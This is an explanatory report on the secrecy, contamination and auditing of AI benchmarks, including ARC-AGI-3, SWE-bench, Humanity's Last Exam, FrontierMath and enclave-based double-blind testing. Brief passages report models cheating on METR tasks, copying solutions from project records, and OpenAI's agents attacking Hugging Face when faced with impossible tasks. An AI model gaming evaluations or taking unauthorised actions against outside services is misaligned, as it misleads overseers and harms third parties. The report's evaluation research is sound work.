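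| Date | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In about six months, models went from failing almost completely to scoring well over half marks on games that the foundation had withheld and designed to differ from the public ones. Leaked games could explain part of the rise, since each evaluation sends the semi-private games to a developer's servers. Developers could also have trained on invented games in the same format. But nobody has reported evidence of a leak, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes behaviour that looks more like learning. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of play.

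### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, and the choice mattered more than the amount of reasoning the model did.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
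| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. A game takes many turns, and the model has to work out the rules as it plays. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier discoveries are not lost. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning turned off. The adapter runs also cost less because the model took fewer actions and used fewer tokens.

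ARC Prize and OpenAI had already disagreed about this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI replied that it reached 38.3% with two settings that customers could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the 38.3% score is unverified. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, answered that general settings available to every customer were acceptable but harnesses built for the test were not.

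The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. One built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, so the improvement was weak evidence of what the model could learn for itself. A general memory feature is different because customers can use it for any long task. The adapter score better indicates what customers can get from Astra, while the standard score is fairer for comparing developers whose memory features differ.

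Readers can easily confuse adapter scores with standard-harness scores. Constantin reports that many articles, including one by her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra's two scores differed by 37 points even though both came from the same withheld games. That is more than twice the largest gap Haimes and colleagues found between the published TruthfulQA and their copy. An evaluator who withholds questions therefore still has to publish the harness and settings so that readers can interpret the score. The harness also affects how long the test stays useful. ARC-AGI-3 can still measure improvement with the standard harness, but it is already saturated with the adapter, because the next model can at best tie Astra's score.

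Measures that protect the questions can affect scores too. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land suggests that part of the gap arose because the official run used OpenAI's no-retention mode, which disabled the tools his system normally used. OpenAI's servers were also unreliable during the run. With 120 semi-private puzzles, chance could also easily produce a gap this size, so the gap is very weak evidence of overfitting to the public puzzles.

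### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR withholds most of the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, but the tasks are becoming less useful because few are long enough to show where the best models start to fail. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable.

Suppose a model completes three of those five tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on tasks of that length would run from about 23% to 88%, so the model might fail most of them or only a few. This uncertainty is partly why METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had an interval of 5 to 40 hours even when METR counted cheating as failure. Adding hundreds of one-hour tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the best models already complete most tasks of that length.

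A test that has become too easy for current models is a particular problem for safety. When a model fails most of the tasks, an evaluator has some evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Once it passes nearly all of them, the evaluator can conclude only that its ability is at least as great as the hardest tasks require. A developer or government deciding whether to release the model may need to know how much greater it is, and the test can't measure that.

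Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR needs to know how long each one takes a skilled person. Ten 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 1,200 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $120,000, not including pay for writing the tasks or repeating failed attempts. Each time models' horizons double, the human work needed for each new task roughly doubles too.

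### What it cost to build ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to build ARC-AGI-3. Its paper lists 17 game developers, along with a lead designer and engineers. The studio began with Unity, a standard tool for making games, but found it too slow and wrote its own software. Each developer usually had three or four games in progress at once. The foundation says thinking of new ideas was often harder than programming them.

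Software then played each game at random for up to a million steps to look for crashes and check that luck was not enough to win. Apart from the deliberately easy opening levels, the foundation aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public then tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It tested 414 candidate games and used 135, or about a third.

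The 486 participants received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each attended once, the foundation paid them between about $56,000 and $83,000 in total, or around $400 to $600 for each game it kept. This is probably a small part of the cost of the test, which also includes the developers' pay, the software and the test centre. Without these sessions, the foundation couldn't claim that ordinary people can solve every game, and a low score might only mean that the games were impossible.

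Running the finished test is also expensive. The eight runs of Astra in the table above cost about $226,000 in total, even though the foundation stops a model that takes five times as many actions as a typical human. That is several times what the foundation probably paid all its human players. By comparison, Land's system cost $38.99 for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, or about $4,700 for the 120 semi-private ones. As tests move from single questions to long tasks, evaluators will have to spend more to test each new model as well as to build each new test.

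Prizes for people who try to beat a test are a separate expense from writing it. The prize pool for the ARC-AGI contests grew from $20,000 in 2020 to $1.1 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2026. Winners must publish their methods, which advances research and helps the foundation find weaknesses in its tests, but also helps everyone score higher on them.

### Are the authors running out?

Money can't solve the problem if too few people can write the questions, and Esposito and Zhang argue that this shortage is the main limit on frontier tests. To write a question hard enough to separate the best models, an author needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement about cases that no rulebook covers, an understanding of how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. Experts may also disagree about the correct answer, so several may have to settle it together.

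Esposito and Zhang call the few people who have all of these abilities the "evaluative 1%". They argue that 10,000 less expert authors can't replace 100 of the best, because the larger group would mostly write more questions that models can already answer. Higher pay would attract some qualified people from other work, but training new ones takes years.

In pay data from micro1, the average premium over a professional's main job was 15% to 25%. It was 35% to 50% for those with the scarcest credentials and most difficult tasks, and close to zero for routine tasks. Much of the premium remained after adjusting for how long the tasks took.

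These figures are consistent with good authors being scarce, but they don't show that authors are becoming scarcer. Showing that would require pay data from several years, with the premium rising as models improve. The 1% figure is also a label rather than a measurement. And people may charge more for AI work for other reasons, such as job insecurity or reluctance to train a possible replacement.

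ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample. Its games require no specialist knowledge, its authors were game developers, and members of the public could check that the games were solvable. Even so, the best models scored below 1% when it came out. Evaluators can therefore sometimes do without authors who know more than the models by finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. But this worked for only about six months, and it can't replace expert questions where the subject itself matters. For example, evaluators need biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

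### Starting the next test early

ARC-AGI-3 took at least eight months to build and about six months to saturate on the adapter harness. The foundation had six games ready for a preview contest in July 2025 and released the full test in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025*, from January 2026, describes the test as the foundation's focus for the previous six months.

If a test takes eight months to build and stays useful for six, an evaluator who starts a replacement only after the old test stops being useful will have no useful test more than half the time. The ARC Prize Foundation avoided this gap by overlapping its projects, previewing ARC-AGI-3 only four months after releasing ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator with steady funding can do this, but one that needs a separate grant for each test may have to wait until the current test is no longer useful.

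A shorter life also makes each month of a test's use more expensive. A hypothetical $1 million test would cost about $17,000 a month if it lasted five years, as ARC-AGI-1 did, but about $167,000 a month if it lasted six months. Keeping the questions secret reduces this monthly cost only if contamination would otherwise have made the test useless sooner. FrontierMath's questions are mostly unpublished, yet the best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests whose questions anyone could download, lasted about as long. Models passed human performance on it within 18 months, according to Esposito and Zhang.

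These comparisons can't show whether withheld tests last longer, because the tests differ in difficulty and were used on different generations of models. A better comparison would use two equally hard sets of questions, one published and one withheld, and record when the same models saturated each. If both were saturated in the same month, secrecy would have made the scores more trustworthy without making the test last longer. Evaluators with matched sets could do this at little extra cost, since they already run models on both.

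For now, an evaluator planning a test of frontier abilities should probably plan for it to stay useful for only six to 18 months. Tests of basic safety can remain useful for much longer. If every current model refuses a set of dangerous requests, the test can no longer rank them, but it can still identify a new model that fails to refuse.

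## What audits of the tests themselves have found

Some questions stay unsolved because their answer keys are wrong, so a test with many errors can seem harder than it is. Anyone can check a published test for errors, but only the evaluator and the people it trusts can check a withheld one. Undetected errors are therefore a drawback of secrecy, one that researchers can measure once somebody checks the test. Between July 2025 and July 2026, auditors reported serious faults in four prominent tests, three with published questions and one with nearly all of its questions withheld.

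### What wrong answers do to a score

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, because the grader rejects one in ten of its correct answers. More generally, if a share e of the key is wrong, the expected score is:

(1 − e) × p + e × q

Here p is the share of sound questions that the model answers correctly, and q is the share of the answer key's wrong answers that it reproduces. On open-ended questions, a model that works out its answers should have a q close to zero, because to reproduce a wrong answer it would have to make the same mistake as the question writer.

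If ten answers in the key to a 100-question test are wrong, a model that scores 97% must have matched at least seven of them. Such a score is a warning sign that the model may have memorised the key or found it during the test. There are also innocent explanations, since the model may share the test writers' misconceptions, or the auditors may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

Errors in a test's answer key can reverse a ranking if a model has memorised them. Suppose the key to a 100-question test contains ten wrong answers. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions scores 81%, while one that solves 80% of them but has memorised the ten wrong answers scores 82%. Without the memorisation, the errors would have lowered both scores but only narrowed the gap from ten points to nine.

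Faulty grading can also raise scores. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overestimates how often models write correct code by about 31% because it leaves out some checks. The discussion also reports that OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, underestimated performance on its browser tasks by 28% because websites used in those tasks had changed since its release.

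Impossible tasks can affect behaviour as well as scores, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's audits of two published coding tests

SWE-bench consists of problems that people reported to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, but not the automatic checks that its repair must pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

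By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults.

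The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was checks that accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code takes. The original programmer had added a function called "get_annotation", and the checks load it by that name, but the problem description doesn't mention it. A model that repaired the tool correctly but chose a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the checks also tested repairs to two others.

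About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If none of these could be solved from the description, a model could not honestly score above about 84%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the limit. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the checks required.

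OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. This is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much the models' scores were inflated, because OpenAI doesn't report for how many problems each model did this.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, because its models compete on the test and it audited problems that one of them had failed. Auditing failed problems is also unlikely to reveal checks that are too lenient. But OpenAI was criticising a test it had built itself, and it exposed memorisation by its own model. Anyone can also look up its examples, so the faults are more credible than they would be on OpenAI's word alone.

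OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken.

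The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faulty tasks that the filter did not flag. The estimate could also be too high, because every task they reviewed had already been flagged as suspect. Reviewing some unflagged tasks as well would have helped to measure both problems.

The engineers considered lenient checks the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the set, mostly make it harder for a correct solution to pass. A model that could not guess the missing requirements would therefore score at most about 75%, but the best score had reached 80.3%. Either good guesses or copying could explain the higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records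 of past changes.

Because the tasks were public, an outside volunteer had also been able to check the whole set. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong discussion, the volunteer reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The upper figure is close to the 25% in OpenAI's audit, although the volunteer gives little detail about the method. Publishing the tasks didn't oblige anyone to fix them, and the test's maintainers didn't reply when the volunteer reported the problem.

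SWE-bench Pro's held-out tasks probably have similar faults, since they come from the same process, but outsiders can't check them. An evaluator can therefore use an audit of the published tasks to identify likely faults in the held-out tasks without disclosing those tasks.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI organised. The organisers published these questions and kept a further set private. About six months later, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in the published questions while trying its own agent on them.

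FutureHouse used an AI agent and outside experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for disagreements about what counts as a contradiction.

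Even a question that seems to have a factual answer can take some work to settle. In a dispute over what snakeflies eat, a participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that there could be no records of them feeding on certain species because nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. But the *Encyclopedia of Insects* reports that people introduced snakeflies there, although they did not become established.

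How the organisers chose questions probably contributed to the errors. They kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps the other 95 along with all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 34%. Careful review could remove many of these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

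This filter can also distort rankings. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) that keeping only questions that five particular models failed puts those models at a disadvantage against any new one. A model used as a filter would score lower than an equally good new model.

The organisers responded with their own check and revised their paper in September 2025. They found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused part of the test. The rate rose to 25% when they counted an answer as disputed if even one expert disagreed, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach.

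The share of questions that an audit counts as flawed can depend heavily on how many experts must object. If three experts review questions that are all sound, and each independently misjudges 10% of them, at least one expert would object to 27% of the questions, but a majority would object to only about 3%. Requiring a majority avoids many of these false alarms, but it can exclude a real error that only one expert recognises.

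Other researchers later revised 1,143 of the test's 2,500 questions, or about 46%, and set aside others that they could not settle. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a process in which two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a third group chose the final version. A revision could change a question's wording or worked solution as well as its answer, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how many answers were wrong. The researchers recorded each change and the reason for it, so others can check the corrections.

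### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath's errors were harder for outsiders to find because Epoch AI had published only 12 of the benchmark's 350 problems. When it released the benchmark, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explains that these errors included fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or grading script.

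The estimate proved far too low. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then checked the dataset, and Epoch AI released a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original test.

Epoch AI had completed the main set of problems in February 2025 and the hardest tier that June, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the errors lasted more than 15 months in the first and almost a year in the second.

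Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted estimates of the models' capabilities more than comparisons between them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the hardest tier before the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the same tier afterwards. These are different models, so the 50-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the correction.

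Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems originally in the hardest tier. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62%. The best score on this tier rose from about 5% to 97.6%, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. Most of the progress must still be real, because a score of 5% on the original tier would be only about 8% on its sound problems.

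Errors in a test can also make models look less capable than they are. Before the correction, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for them may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

If the 12 public problems had been a random sample, about five would probably have had errors, and the chance that none did would have been about 0.1%. A careful outside review could then have exposed the errors much earlier. But an evaluator has good reason to choose its best problems as public examples, and those would reveal little about the rest. A random sample, chosen before anyone knows which problems have errors, would be more useful.

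### Why the error rates are not comparable

| Test | Who could read it | Who reported the errors | Time in use before the audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Anyone | FutureHouse | 6 months | About 29% of 321 chemistry and biology questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | OpenAI | 18 months | At least 59.4% of 138 problems that o3 often failed |
| SWE-bench Pro | Anyone, for the public part | OpenAI | At least 8 months | About 30% of 731 public tasks |
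| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and, for most problems, OpenAI | Epoch AI | 15 months for the main set | 42% of 350 problems |

The percentages in the table can't show whether withheld tests have more errors than published ones. OpenAI looked for faults in SWE-bench Verified where it most expected to find them, while Epoch AI's figure covers the whole of FrontierMath. The auditors also counted different things. FutureHouse counted conflicts with published research, OpenAI counted unfair or lenient checks, and Epoch AI counted errors in mathematics problems. A mathematician can often prove that an answer is wrong, but engineers may reasonably disagree about whether a programmer should have guessed a requirement.

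The delays are slightly more informative. FrontierMath's errors lasted longer than those in Humanity's Last Exam, but not as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, which anyone could read. Three of the four audits came out in 2026, partly because AI models had become good enough to help with them. OpenAI notes that faults have recently become easier to detect. A better comparison would have the same auditors check a mix of public and held-out tasks from SWE-bench Pro without knowing which were which.

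### Access without an audit

Publishing a test doesn't ensure that anyone will check it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Of the results collected, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. These figures concern scores rather than answer keys, but checking an answer key usually takes more work than rerunning a test.

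The audit of SWE-bench Pro needed at least 1,430 reviews by engineers. If each review took an hour and engineers were paid $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $143,000. Few volunteers could afford this, so the organisations most likely to audit a demanding test are developers and other companies with an interest in its results.

Evaluators can also give named outsiders access to a withheld test. According to Truong and colleagues, the College Board keeps confidential the current questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, but outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform and whether results are consistent. Scale AI let peer reviewers see all of GSM1k.

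Access to a test's content is not enough to get its errors corrected if the outsider has no duty to look for them or report them. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had all 290 of the unpublished problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. The correction still did not come out until 2026, and OpenAI helped with it by auditing the data. A developer is also an awkward choice of auditor, because it has more reason to challenge reference answers that count against its models than incorrect ones that its models matched.

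Using a developer's model to audit a withheld test creates another risk, because the evaluator has to send the questions, and perhaps the answers, to the developer's servers. The evaluator could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may miss errors that a stronger one would find. Human experts also need to verify any corrections independently. If they accept an AI model's answers without checking them, similar models will score well on the corrected test even where those answers are wrong.

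## Trials of ways to keep a test secret and still let others check it

Auditors need to see a test to find its errors, but each person or server that sees the questions could leak them. Researchers have proposed four ways to ease this conflict. An evaluator can run the test inside a sealed computing environment, publish the questions without the full answers, release the test after using it, or keep the questions secret and publish how it built the test. The first two have had small trials, the third is mostly a proposal, and support for the fourth comes from examples in other fields.

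### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem between a model's owner, M, and an evaluator, E. Each has a set of information it wants to keep private, P, and a set it needs from the other, R. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

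An evaluator may need to examine a model's internal workings or test a version without safeguards. The developer wants to protect both, because the model was expensive to train and the version without safeguards could do harm. The evaluator wants to hide its questions from the developer, but must send them to the developer's servers to get answers.

Some conflicts between evaluators and developers have simple solutions. An evaluator needs to know whether it tested the same version that customers use, but the developer may prefer to hide this. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how that version works. But they find that methods for giving outsiders access are rarely designed with the evaluator's privacy in mind.

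### The five options in TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes software from Microsoft Research India that can run a private test in five ways. Three of them require complete trust in whoever receives the private material, whether the developer receives the questions, the evaluator receives the model, or a third party receives both.

The other two try to reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate the score jointly, without either side revealing its data to the other.

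Rajore and colleagues timed three of the options on a public test of 5,153 questions, using Llama 2 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

| Method | Time per question | Approximate time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party sees both | 0.053 seconds | 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

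The enclave added about 1% to the running time, and about 18% for BERT, a much smaller model. Each figure is an average of only ten samples. Multi-party computation was over 200 times slower and sent about 39 gigabytes per question. Rajore and colleagues consider this overhead tractable, but it would be a serious obstacle for a frontier model that writes thousands of words of reasoning. Multi-party computation also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

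### How an enclave proves what it ran

An enclave creates a new encryption key when it starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when it stops. This hides the data from the computer's owner. But an evaluator also needs to know what program will handle its questions, and enclaves prove this through a process called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the steps:

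1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash.
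3. The enclave produces a signed report of these hashes. The report includes a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can rebuild it and calculate the correct hashes.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator sends its questions through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

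The developer makes the same checks before sending its model. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because some of the lowest-level software is secret and anyone who obtained the numbers built into the chip could forge a report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer and the computer's owner could defeat the system by colluding.

Attestation proves which program ran, but that program could still copy the questions and send them out. Each side therefore has to inspect the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, cannot send data anywhere.

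### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets two organisations approve and run a joint computation. In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed the procedure with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so there was nothing to protect. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computing time.

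In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a real proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and real secret questions. One set of questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The trial used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, ran these prompts and graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore.

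OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or responses. The technical report supports this less strongly, because it discloses three compromises:

- Google could not remove its proprietary functions from the software that runs Gemini without too much engineering work, so outsiders could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
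- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The pilot also ran on Google's cloud, although Intel and NVIDIA made the chips that encrypted the data. An enclave works best when the owner of the computers has no reason to want the secrets inside. Google, whose model was being tested, owned the computers, wrote the code that nobody else could inspect, and vouched for the report. The pilot probably protects well against accidents, such as a routine log ending up in training data, but less well against a developer determined to see the questions. A trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing, and the 2024 rehearsal did use Microsoft's.

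Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the participants call "frontier-class", is a small model that fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Holding a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take at least 13 such processors. Connecting many enclaves creates new risks. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

Employees of the participating organisations wrote the technical report. The lead author, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. The report gives no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure works on a small model but not whether it changes what evaluators find.

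### What double-blind testing is worth to an evaluator

Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, according to an NVIDIA estimate that Trask and colleagues cite. Most of the cost is in legal agreements and code review. A large evaluator could spread that cost over many tests, but a university group might find it too expensive for a single test. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined to use PySyft in evaluations and help develop voluntary standards, which could eventually save each pair of organisations from negotiating its own arrangement.

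The benefit is larger for a test that would stay useful for a long time if it didn't leak. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, an enclave that stopped all leakage from the withheld test would raise the test's lifetime value by 45% with slow progress (from 3.45 to 5) but by only 3% with fast progress (from 0.81 to 0.83). Double-blind testing therefore makes more sense for safety questions that stay useful for years than for a reasoning test that will soon be too easy for models.

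A developer that never sees the prompts can't monitor them for misuse, which is Anthropic's reason for retaining prompts. Enclaves also restrict outgoing connections, so they are poorly suited to tests in which an agent needs the live internet.

### Publishing questions with a random answer

*CapBencher* (2026) lets anyone read the questions and run the test. The evaluator rewrites each question to have several correct answers and puts only one of them, picked at random, in the published answer key.

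*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025), which calls the same idea PhishBencher, gives a simple example. The model has to multiply 3 by 6, then add a number it picks at random from 1, 5, 10 and 15. The correct answers are 19, 23, 28 and 33. If the answer key lists only 23, a model that multiplies correctly will match it a quarter of the time. Over many such questions, a model that hasn't seen the key should average no more than 25%. Offering two numbers instead of four would raise this cap to 50%.

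A score well above the cap suggests that the model learned the published answers. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a cap of 50%. A perfect honest model would match the key 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

A model that scores 60% has 120 matches, about 2.8 standard deviations more than expected. A perfect honest model would score this high only about three times in 1,000. On a 50-question test, it would score at least 60% about one time in ten, so the alarm needs a fairly long test. An evaluator that checks hundreds of models should also set a stricter threshold, or it will eventually accuse an honest developer.

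Ishida and colleagues deliberately trained models on the modified tests and detected the contamination across various models, datasets and training methods. They could also detect it when models had trained on translations of the questions, and this was easier when the language was similar to the original. In another experiment, they used software that repeatedly combined models and kept the combinations that scored best. This pushed scores past the 50% cap, so the method can also reveal when models have been overfitted to a withheld test through repeated scoring.

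These experiments show that the alarm can detect contamination that researchers created on purpose. They don't show how often it would catch a real developer, and the arithmetic suggests that it could miss a lot of contamination in weaker models. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of the questions, so it scores 30% under a 50% cap. If it memorises a fifth of the published answers, it scores:

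0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%

This is still below the cap, so it would not look suspicious. But anyone who doubled the score to allow for the cap would conclude that the model could solve 88% of the questions. With a cap of 25%, the same memorisation would raise the score from 15% to 32%, which is above the cap and therefore suspicious. Ishida and colleagues likewise found that lower caps tend to reveal contamination after less training on the test.

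Lower caps also make it harder to compare models. Suppose two models that have not trained on the test's answers can solve 80% and 70% of the questions. With a cap of 50% they score 40% and 35%, and with a cap of 25% they score 20% and 17.5%. To tell them apart as reliably as an ordinary test would, an evaluator would need about five times as many questions with the 50% cap and 13 times as many with the 25% cap. *CapBencher* reports that modified tests still rank models in the same order, but the order is much easier to preserve when the models differ a lot or the test is long.

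A developer can also avoid detection by paying experts to work out the true answers and training on those, because its model would then approach the cap but not exceed it. The method is therefore better at detecting leaked answer keys than at preventing developers from practising on the questions.

This approach requires little extra work from the evaluator, mainly rewriting the questions. Because users run the test themselves, the evaluator still gets the audience and citations of a published test. The evaluator can also keep the true answers and use them to calculate a more precise final score.

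Outsiders can find some errors too. If someone works out that 3 times 6 is 18 but the published answer is 26, the key must be wrong, because 26 isn't one of the four possible answers. But outsiders have to solve the question themselves to notice this, and a wrong answer will sometimes match one of the four by chance.

### Releasing the test after use

An evaluator can also keep a test secret until models have taken it, then publish everything. The LLM Olympiad, proposed in 2026, would do this with a sealed exam. PeerBench, which Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, would instead keep a pool of questions, replace some of them regularly, and have outside reviewers check them.

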